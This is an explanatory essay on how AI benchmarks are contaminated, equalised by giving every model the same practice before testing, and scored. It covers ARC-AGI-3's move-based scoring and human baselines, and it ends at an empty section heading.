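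*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes ArxivRoll, a system that uses secret test questions and replaces them every six months. It makes the questions from passages in newly posted research papers. The model has to put shuffled sentences in order, choose sentences to fill gaps, or pick the sentence that comes next. After testing, the researchers publish the questions so that others can check them, and declare them expired. The resulting rankings agree fairly well with those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. The rank correlations are between 0.61 and 0.76, where 1 would mean an identical order. However, ordering sentences is a narrow skill, and many evaluators want to measure something else.

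Neither secrecy nor renewal stops a developer from generating practice questions of the same kind.

### The evidence of ARC-like training data

The ARC Prize Foundation thinks this has happened to its own benchmarks. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The Foundation used private puzzles for official scoring and made sure all the puzzles were reasonably distinct, which should have ruled out memorised answers.

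Its explanation is that current reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can adapt what they have learned to somewhat different puzzles. They can therefore benefit from practice on puzzles that merely resemble the private ones, as the public puzzles did. Developers can also make practice material automatically. They ask a model to invent and solve puzzles, keep the solutions that a program confirms, train the model on the reasoning behind those solutions, and repeat. After millions of puzzles, the model would have practised something close to almost every private puzzle and would need little ability to adapt.

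The Foundation's evidence comes from its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids as numbers. The model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." These are the colours ARC uses for 3 and 6, but the Foundation's prompt had not given the colours or mentioned ARC. If the model had picked from ARC's ten colours at random, it would have got both right about once in 90 attempts. The Foundation concludes that ARC data is represented well enough in the model for it to recognise the puzzles from the format alone.

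That much is convincing, but it doesn't establish that Google trained the model densely on generated puzzles, or that such training explains its score. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, and the model could have learned the colours from them or from people's discussions of them. The Foundation calls the quotation "one bit of evidence" and leaves open whether the training was intentional. The NVIDIA team that won the Foundation's 2025 contest did generate synthetic puzzles for training. This is some indirect support because it shows that the method works, but it doesn't show whether Google used it.

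For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation deliberately designed the private games to share few mechanics with the public ones. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for each private one. To test novelty, the designers treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

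A set like this protects better against lookalikes but makes the comparison less clear. The private games are also much harder than the public ones, so a model's lower score on them could reflect either a lack of practice or the added difficulty. Developers could still generate a wide variety of their own games for training. The Foundation intends its official leaderboard to cover only systems that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark, but it can't inspect the training data of a closed model.

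### Practice that no safeguard catches

Some training would prepare a system for a test and still pass every check for overlap. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated 1,535 command-line tasks based on professional work and recorded one model's attempts at them. After checking for overlap with the benchmarks, they trained another model, with 27 billion parameters, on 2,852 of the recordings. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 46.8% to 60.7%.

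The model also improved on tests of a different kind, so it seems to have learned more than the format of one test. Its pass rate on AutomationBench, which covers business automation, rose from 5.5% to 17.2%. To compare it fairly with a model that had no such practice, the evaluator has to equalise the practice, because keeping the test secret would not remove the advantage.

### Matching the held-out items to the claim

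How different the test has to be from the training data depends on the claim. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, distinguish four levels of generality and looked at whether 17 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) held out the right material:

| What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did |
|---|---|---|
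| One fixed kind of problem, such as US grade-school maths | New samples of that kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights after the website changes | Samples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

The count was generous because Kapoor and colleagues also accepted benchmarks whose makers only said they intended to add a suitable held-out set. Seven of the 17 had no such set and no sign that one would be added. The classification involved some guesswork because many benchmark makers had not made clear how general their claims were meant to be.

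The WebArena benchmark has 812 tasks on copies of six websites. The top agent in mid-2024, STeP, completed 35.8% of them, over ten percentage points more than the next best, but its developers had written in procedures for the benchmark's tasks. To open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, the agent added "/user/" and the person's name to the web address. This fails if the site changes its addresses, and it doesn't work on other websites. Kapoor and colleagues note that the design made sense for the developers' aim of handling a fixed set of known tasks. But the leaderboard would have misled a company that wanted an agent for the web in general.

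A learned system can struggle with new examples even when they are of the same kind as those it trained on. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* using Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with program-generated levels. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, to train agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, then tested them on new levels. Agents trained on small sets did much better on their training levels than on new ones. In some games, they needed as many as 10,000 training levels before this gap closed.

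In another experiment, the agents always played the levels in the same order, roughly as in the Atari games that researchers had long used as a benchmark. Most agents became competent at the first several levels. Cobbe and colleagues then put the levels in random order and found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general. Testing on a new sample of levels was enough to reveal this, but it would not have shown how well the agents could play new games. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 competition for which the organisers made four additional games and held them out.

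Several more recent agent benchmarks fit on Kapoor and colleagues' scale. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench provide new samples of one task, software repair. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 existing programming tasks, so it tests agents under changed conditions. ARC-AGI-3 holds out whole games, each with its own rules and goal. None of them holds out whole domains, so a high score on any one would not establish that an agent can handle every kind of work.

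### What happened when researchers repeated old tests

The best-known retest was in image recognition. For almost a decade, researchers had compared their systems on the same test images from two collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They didn't train on these images, but they used the test scores to choose between designs, and doing this repeatedly can fit a system to a particular test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new images from the original sources and followed the original procedures as closely as they could.

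Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The rankings hardly changed, though, and a straight line described the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, a system that scored 80% would drop to 68.6%, and one that scored 70% would drop to 57.5%. The better system's lead would grow from 10 points to about 11. If the later systems had improved by fitting the old images, their lead should have shrunk.

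Recht and colleagues divided the drop into parts due to overuse of the old test, differences between the old and new images, and sampling error. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error was about one point. They attributed most of the drop to the new images being slightly harder. Small choices in how they selected images had a large effect on scores. From one pool of correctly labelled images, they could assemble a test set that lowered the average score by 12 points or one that raised it by 2, depending on how readily human workers had recognised the images. They could not rule out that overuse of the old test had added the same amount to every system's drop.

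In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a reason why the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new images by the share of workers who accepted the label, but they had asked only about ten workers per image. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each. A few will come up heads every time and be mistaken for coins that always land heads. Similarly, some harder images had high acceptance rates by chance and were matched with easier ones. With 40 workers per image, the average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. After correcting for this error, they could not account for about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

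Researchers have run similar retests on language models, but these models' training data may contain the test itself. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) tested 47 public models on 3,691 questions, both in the original wording and in paraphrase. The models' rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places.

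Xiao and Cheng checked whether the comparison could detect contamination by applying it to copies of Llama 2 that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. Training on the test questions gave an average advantage of 19 points on the original wording, and training on the legitimate practice questions gave none. The comparison failed to detect models that had trained on the paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng could detect those models only by comparing scores on the paraphrases with scores on newly generated questions, where the advantage was 33 points.

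Xiao and Cheng also had to allow for difficulty, as in the ImageNet case. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, even the uncontaminated models did 21 points worse on the paraphrases, because the rewording had made the questions harder. They therefore subtracted an original Llama 2 model's drop from every other model's. But *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* cites an audit that found significant contamination of Llama 2 in over 16% of MMLU, and the subtraction would hide any contamination that the other models shared with Llama 2. The study is better evidence that the models' rankings held than that contamination hadn't inflated their scores, and it covers only older models, from the time of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5.

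The evidence on newer models is thinner. *Benchleaking* tested two of them on 89 programming tasks and on MaxxBench, which was made by changing those tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on MaxxBench, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi's lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5, the opposite of the ImageNet pattern, but with two models and 89 tasks, that could be chance. The changes may also have made the tasks harder, and *Benchleaking* had no uncontaminated model with which to measure how much harder.

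Including such a reference model makes a retest far more informative. Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 old questions and 68% on 500 new ones, while a reference model that cannot have seen the old questions drops from 70% to 62%. The new questions then seem to be about 8 points harder, so contamination could explain the other 4 points of the first model's 12-point drop. If we treat the four results as independent, the margin of error on those 4 points is about 8 points either way, so the evaluator would need many more questions before concluding that the first model's score was contaminated. A suitable reference model can also be hard to find. Xiao and Cheng examined 12 models and 11 benchmarks and found that, for nine of the benchmarks, every model was recent enough to have seen the questions.

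## Giving every system the same practice before comparing them

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced the term "training on the test task" for practice on the kind of task tested. They don't regard it as cheating. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, but users want it to answer questions and solve problems, so developers have good reason to bring training closer to use. Qwen 1.5's developers included instruction data (requests paired with good responses) in pretraining. StableLM 2's developers rewrote part of their data to look more like question answering, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixes by testing candidates on benchmarks.

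Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had a real advantage there, and the organisers did not ban such training. But anyone using the results to predict a race at sea level had to allow for that advantage. The same goes for people who use benchmark scores to predict how models will do elsewhere.

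The advantage can be large even when the test questions are kept out of the training data. For *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple ranked web documents by their similarity to the training examples of ten well-known benchmarks. After removing text that overlapped with the test questions, they pretrained models on the best-matching tenth. These models needed less than half the compute to match models trained on a leading general-purpose selection of text, though their broader abilities were somewhat weaker.

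### Older and newer models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked for this effect in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023, because developers began around then to report practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. Moving the cutoff by two months either way did not change the findings.

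Newer models often have more computing power behind them, so the comparison had to allow for that. The researchers estimated each model's pretraining compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Pythia 6.9B, for example, has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which makes about 1.2 × 10²² arithmetic operations. They then fitted this equation to the scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems:

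A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r + ε

- **A** is the model's accuracy.
- **r** is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU because each question has four options.
- **C** is the pretraining compute, and **c** is the point on the logarithmic scale where scores start to rise. For smaller models the whole first term is zero.
- **α** is how fast accuracy rises with log C after that point.
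- **N** is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so **θ** is the newer models' average lead at the same compute.
- **ε** is random noise.

The estimated lead, θ, was about 7 percentage points on MMLU (0.073) and 19 on GSM8K (0.191). Both estimates were statistically significant, with each family of related models treated as one group.

The newer models might have been better built, or they might have had more practice. To separate these explanations, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model (trained it further on a small, specific set of examples). They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems with solutions for GSM8K. Each model went through its set three times.

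After that, they found no significant gap on either benchmark. The older models had gained far more from the practice, and some had risen from the level of guessing, as expected if the newer models had already had plenty. But the evidence that the gap closed is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. In a second version of the analysis, the remaining gap was −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and 0.0 on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. The GSM8K result is therefore compatible with a true difference of six points in either direction.

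The fine-tuning could also have favoured the older models. Several newer models got worse at the usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, so the researchers had to cut the rate to a tenth for them. As a check, they gave only the newer models the best of five learning rates for MMLU. The estimated gap moved from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones, so the choice of learning rate made little difference.

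### Creating the gap and removing it again

If practice explains the newer models' lead, giving older models practice should produce a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this using only the older models. They kept the originals as a control group and fine-tuned copies of the larger ones for one pass through the practice data. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. When the researchers gave both groups further practice, the difference was no longer significant.

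This shows that practice is enough to create a gap of the observed size, and that giving every model more practice can remove it. It doesn't establish that the newer models got their lead that way. Another experiment supports that account by ruling out one rival explanation, that the newer models had memorised MMLU questions.

The experiment used ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, and HellaSwag, in which a model chooses a sensible ending. Evaluators usually score these two without showing the model a list of options. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable answer as its choice. Newer models had no significant lead under this scoring. When the researchers listed the four options and asked for a choice, as in MMLU, newer models led by roughly as much as they had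 on MMLU. That lead disappeared after the models practiced on the MMLU fine-tuning set.

They also did the reverse and scored MMLU without listing the options, and the newer models' lead disappeared. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats. More likely, the newer models had become good at multiple-choice questions without knowing much more than older models with the same compute.

Newer models also led on benchmarks that people had chosen for their lack of contamination. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test whose makers restrict access to the questions, their lead was significant, and equal practice reduced it to 0.2 points or less. The same happened on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark that was then very new. But on the harder MMLU-Pro and the hardest problems in MATH, equal practice reduced the lead by only 19% and 33%, respectively, and it remained significant on both.

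Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their practice data was a poor match for these two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, and most of the practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. That supports their explanation, but newer models may also be somewhat better at hard questions for other reasons.

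Equal practice also changed conclusions about particular models. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved by 21. Qwen 1.5 had seemed clearly superior to Llama 2 and Pythia at equal training compute, but after practice the three families followed much the same trend. Comparing models by training compute leaves out reductions in the cost of running them. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to train, but it is much cheaper to run because it has only 8 billion parameters.

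### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models perform at chance and larger ones abruptly do much better. Older models' MMLU scores fit this description, staying near chance (25%) up to about 10²² operations, roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B. After the models practiced on 64,000 questions, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly the compute of Pythia 410M and about a seventeenth of the earlier threshold. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in accuracy before practice and 95% after.

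Schaeffer and colleagues attributed emergence to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for coming closer to the right answer. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still saw the jump on MMLU when they used the Brier score, which depends on the probability the model gives each option. Lack of practice seems the better explanation for MMLU, and they found a similar pattern on GSM8K. Other abilities might behave differently, but an evaluator who finds a small model at chance should give it some practice and test it again before concluding that the ability needs a larger model.

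### Whether benchmarks then agree on a ranking

Different benchmarks often rank the same models differently, even when the benchmarks are supposed to test the same skill. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, asked how much of this disagreement comes from unequal practice. They took 61 open models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks with training sets of at least 1,000 examples. In a procedure they call train-before-test, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of each model on each benchmark's training set before testing it on that benchmark, which made 1,464 fine-tuned models.

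They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two typical benchmarks went from agreeing on about 76% of pairs of models to about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

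Agreement alone doesn't prove that the new rankings are right, since fine-tuning could have imposed the same wrong order on every benchmark. As some evidence against that, Zhang and colleagues ranked the base models, before any fine-tuning, by how well they predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. This ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78, so the benchmark rankings reflect something that was already in the base models.

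But some of the agreement may be of little use to a buyer, because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and any two benchmarks should rank the largest models above the smallest. The researchers also left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with practice, and one whose original ranking conflicted with nearly all the others. Excluding them is reasonable if they were faulty, but the result may not extend to every benchmark.

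Benchmarks can also disagree for reasons other than unequal practice. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks that both test models on rating the severity of vulnerabilities and identifying attackers. Their rankings of the same ten models had a tau of only 0.29 on the first task and 0.24 on the second. The two benchmarks had incompatible rules for extracting and scoring answers, which more practice for the models wouldn't fix.

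### Practising on the test questions without the answers

Train-before-test needs practice data, and the choice of data can affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections of worked solutions. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the collection. Choosing a different collection could therefore reverse many rankings. Some benchmarks, such as the AIME exam, have no official training set.

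Wang and Heckel therefore use the test questions themselves for practice, but without the answers. Their method is a form of test-time learning that relies on reinforcement learning, and it has two stages:

1. **One question with its answer.** The model attempts a single question many times and receives a reward whenever it is right. This teaches it what kind of response the test requires.
2. **The test questions without answers.** The model answers each question 32 times and receives a reward for every answer that matches the most common one. If 20 of the 32 attempts give 42, those 20 earn the reward, whether or not 42 is correct.

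The second stage can only work if the model's most common answer is usually better than a guess. Without the first stage, it can fail badly. On a benchmark of clinical diagnosis, a general-purpose model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to make its answers agree by diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. It was right 25% of the time.

With both stages, the method gave much steadier results than fine-tuning on the public collections. Using a different question in stage one, which has only one, changed accuracy on MATH500 by less than one point. In a trial on GSM8K, the method took 6.6 times as long as testing the model directly, while ordinary fine-tuning took 32 times as long.

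Wang and Heckel then applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of that model that other researchers had trained to reason better. In the published results, these versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After the two stages, the difference nearly vanished, and the base model beat some of the others. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, however, kept a consistent lead. Its developers had trained it on the output of a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel suggest that this can improve reasoning in a way that ordinary practice doesn't.

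They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. If theirs were the only evidence, I would state this conclusion more cautiously, because the treatment resembles what it is supposed to control for.

Several of the improved versions were trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems, and the two stages gave the base model the same kind of training. The result shows that the base model can catch up quickly and with a single labelled answer. It doesn't show whether the model learned to reason or only to show reasoning it already had.

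The size of the change is also uncertain. Wang and Heckel took the scores before treatment from other researchers' papers but measured the scores after treatment themselves. For a small Llama model, the improved version's lead fell from 49 points to 6, but that version's score also dropped, from 50.0% to 46.3%. Differences in the test setup may explain part of such changes.

More obviously, the models might adapt to the particular test questions. To check this, Wang and Heckel split MATH500 in half, let the models practise on 250 questions and tested them on the rest. Accuracy on the two halves was almost the same for every model. Evaluators can routinely split the questions this way so that the final score comes from questions the model has not practised on. The practice method doesn't suit programming tasks, because two correct programs can look quite different, so a majority vote means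 little.

### The procedure, with an example

To compare two models after equal practice, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Confirm that the comparison is about what the models can do after the same preparation.
2. Collect practice examples of the kind tested, remove any that overlap with the held-out set, and reserve some as a validation set for choosing settings.
3. Score both models as they are.
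4. Train a copy of each on the same examples. Try the same number of learning rates for each model and keep the copy that does best on the validation set.
5. Increase the practice until scores on the validation set level off.
6. Score the final copies on the held-out set, and publish the scores from before and after along with the practice data.

Suppose that model A's developers trained it on many multiple-choice questions and model B's developers did not. The accuracies on 1,000 held-out questions might be:

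| Practice examples | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 74% |
| 5,000 | 80% | 82% |
| 20,000 | 81% | 86% |
| 40,000 | 81% | 86% |

Model A leads by 17 points at first and trails by 5 at the end. The final difference has a sampling error of about 3 points either way, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. An evaluator who stopped at 1,000 examples would have picked the wrong model despite giving both the same practice, because model A's earlier training would still have been raising its score.

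Giving every model ample practice also leaves developers with less to gain from preparing for a particular benchmark. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, estimated this effect using Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without equal practice, 18 extra training steps of eight examples each would have been enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 steps for every model, it would have taken 384,668 more, or about three million examples, a figure they extrapolated from fitted curves. They also prove that enough equal practice can remove the incentive altogether, but they assume that the more capable model always scores higher after the same total practice, so the proof can't be used to show that the adjusted ranking is correct.

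### Objections, and when to leave the score alone

One objection is that nobody can buy the model the evaluator has trained. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and say their method measures a model's potential, while direct testing measures whether it is ready for use. LM-Harmony's *train-before-test* leaderboard ranks models after equal fine-tuning, so it is meant for people who will fine-tune a model on their own data, and the objection matters little for them.

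Giving closed models the same practice is harder because some companies don't easily let outsiders fine-tune them. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies, perhaps fairly, but an evaluator may still have to compare two such models now. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt is a weak substitute for fine-tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model five examples with each MMLU and GSM8K question, and the gaps of 7 and 19 points still appeared. An evaluator who can't equalise practice can honestly report the direct scores, but not claim that one model has greater underlying ability.

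Suitable data may also be missing, or a developer may have private data that nobody else can match. How closely the practice data must resemble the test seems to vary. Multiple-choice practice from other benchmarks was enough to close the gap on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, whereas the choice of worked solutions made a large difference on MATH500. An evaluator with several plausible sets of practice data should try more than one and report whether the ranking changes.

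These studies cover open models with at most 70 billion parameters, most of them from 2024 or earlier, so they don't establish how much equal practice would change the ranking of today's leading models.

The unadjusted score is the right one when people will use the system as it comes. A hospital that buys a finished diagnostic system needs to know how often that system is right, and any practice its developers gave it is part of what the hospital is paying for. A rival system that could do better after 20,000 practice examples is useful to the hospital only if someone will provide those examples.

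## Measuring how fast a system learns

Comparing systems after equal practice shows how good each one can become, but not how quickly it learns. Speed matters when the tasks keep changing, because the system has to practice again after each change. To measure speed, the evaluator records scores during practice as well as at the end. Plotting these scores against experience gives a learning curve, where experience can be measured in training examples, attempts at a task or moves in a game.

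### How one pair of curves can have two winners

Suppose two systems each work through 600 tasks of similar difficulty and find out after each one whether they were right. The table gives the number of correct answers in each hundred:

| System | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 55 | 62 | 66 | 68 | 69 | 360 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 45 | 75 | 85 | 90 | 325 |

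System B has the higher final score, 90 against 69, but System A has the higher total because it was ahead for the first 300 tasks. Which system needs less experience to reach a threshold depends on the threshold. If it is 60 correct out of 100, A reaches it in its third hundred tasks and B in its fourth. If it is 80, B reaches it in its fifth hundred and A never does.

The final score suits a buyer who can train the system before using it. The total suits a buyer who will use the system straight away and for whom every mistake matters, but the comparison depends on when the test stops. If both systems stayed at their last level, B would be ahead after 800 tasks, with 505 correct answers to 498. A threshold suits a buyer who needs the system to reach a certain standard. The evaluator should set the threshold before seeing the results, because either system can win depending on which threshold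 is chosen.

A's head start may come from earlier training, in which case the total partly measures what A already knew. Subtracting the starting score puts A at a disadvantage, because A had less room to improve: B improves by 80 and A by 29. Publishing the whole curve is safest.

A rising curve doesn't prove that a system is learning, because the later tasks may be easier. The evaluator can check this with a second run in which the system's memory starts empty on every task. If the curve rises just as much in that run, the rise is due to easier tasks.

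### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 measures a player's experience by counting moves. The ARC Prize Foundation released this set of 25 public and 110 private games in March 2026. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules, the goal or what the keys do. In its prompt, the foundation tells a model only that it is playing a game, that it should win and how to reply. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

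Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random moves sometimes solve it, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players need only basic notions of objects, shapes, physics and purposeful behaviour.

Players use some moves to find out how the game works and others to carry out a plan. ARC Prize counts both kinds and plots the level reached against the number of moves used, which gives a learning curve for a single game. In one game from a trial competition described in its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the winning program clicked without result for nearly 350 moves, then learned which cells responded to clicks and began to use them.

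In the same competition, the ranking of two programs depended on the choice of measure. A program called Blind Squirrel completed 13 levels in 109,108 moves and scored 6.71%. Another, Fluxonian, completed only five levels but used 11,890 moves, and scored 8.04%. Blind Squirrel would have ranked higher if the score had counted only completed levels.

To find out how many moves people need, the foundation brought members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. The testers had never seen the games and got one attempt at each. The foundation's paper reports ten testers per game, but the records released with ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show between 10 and 54 for each public game.

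The foundation kept a game only if at least two people completed it, so it describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, though a typical person may not be able to solve them all. In the public records, players completed the game in 145 of 342 plays (42%). All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

### From moves to a score

The score for a completed level compares the agent's moves with a human baseline:

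S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here h is the baseline number of moves and a is the agent's number. An uncompleted level scores 0. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on:

E = min[ (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + … + n) ]

The game has n levels and the agent completes the first k. The first term in the brackets is a cap, so speed on early levels cannot make up for missing later ones. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of E over all games.

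Suppose an agent completes four levels of a five-level game:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's moves | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 7.03 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 46.9%. Its weighted completion, which ignores speed, would be 10/15, or 66.7%. Level 3, where the agent took twice as many moves as the baseline, accounts for 15 of the roughly 20 percentage points between the two scores.

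Squaring the ratio makes that penalty heavier. Without the squaring, the agent would have scored 54%. The foundation squares the ratio so that an agent that takes twice as many moves as a person gets less than half the credit.

The paper sets n, the number of levels, to 5 in its formula, although its design rules require at least six. According to *Schema* (2026), the 25 public games have 183 levels, or about seven each. The formula works for any number of levels, but the last level carries less weight in longer games, falling from a third of the score with five levels to a quarter with seven.

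To save money, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the typical human number of moves on a level. By then the agent could earn only about 4% on that level, so the foundation considers the effect on scores negligible. This is true for the level itself, but if stopping also ends the game, the agent loses the chance to score on later levels, which carry more weight.

### The cap and the human baseline

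The foundation's documents give different maximum scores for completing a level quickly. In the text of its paper, level scores range from 0% to 115%, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also sets the maximum at 1.15. But the formula in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which allows a score of 1.15², or about 132%.

If the agent in the example had finished level 4 in 20 moves, it would score 55.5% for the game by the formula and 50.9% with a 115% cap. The change log in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Quickstart* supports the lower cap, because it lists an increase "from 100% to 115%". Anyone recomputing scores should check the scoring code and state which cap they used. The choice of cap doesn't affect the score of an agent that matches the baseline on every level, because a game score can't exceed 100%.

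The definition of the baseline has also changed. At launch it was the second-best player, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* dates the switch to the median player to 14 April 2026. The foundation had found a level where an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest route, so the old baseline partly depended on luck. It raised the cap the same day because players who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could still score below 100%. Together the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

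"Median" is still not precise enough when an even number of people complete a level. The paper and the scoring methodology use the upper median, which is the slower of the two middle players. The developer documentation from ARC Prize instead describes the baseline figures as average action counts. Suppose four people complete a level in 18, 20, 30 and 44 moves, and an agent takes 30:

| Baseline | Moves | Agent's level score |
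|---|---|---|
| Second-best player | 20 | 44% |
| Ordinary median | 25 | 69% |
| Mean | 28 | 87% |
| Upper median | 30 | 100% |

Only people who completed a level count towards its baseline, and on a hard late level these may be just the strongest players. For example, two of twelve people finished the public game sp80, so the baseline for its last level comes from the slower of the two. A baseline therefore represents a typical successful player, who may be much better than a typical person.

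### What GPT-6 Astra's result shows

In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% on one of the two private sets, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With a simpler harness (the software around a model that feeds it input and keeps its memory), its best score was 62.7%. With the better harness and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. On average it used 51.7% fewer moves per level.

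The foundation concludes that Astra surpassed human parity on its measure of action efficiency. It found that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, the model generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even after they could solve the games. It doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation says they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

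A low move count also doesn't show that Astra learned the rules faster. It may have needed just as many moves to discover them and then planned shorter routes. An evaluator could separate learning the rules from planning routes by having people and models play each level again while they still remember it. If a person takes 40 moves the first time and 25 the second, and a model takes 22 and then 20, the person used about 15 moves to explore and the model about two.

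momom2, a reader of the paper, objected in *momom2's Shortform* that the score penalizes play below human level and hides differences above it, which makes it nearly a yes-or-no measure. The objection seems right about play above human level. Using half the baseline's moves scores no higher than using 13% fewer, so the score could not have shown how far ahead Astra was, though the raw move counts did. Below human level, the score does vary, but it drops steeply, to 25% at twice the baseline's moves and 11% at three times.

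### Transfer and forgetting

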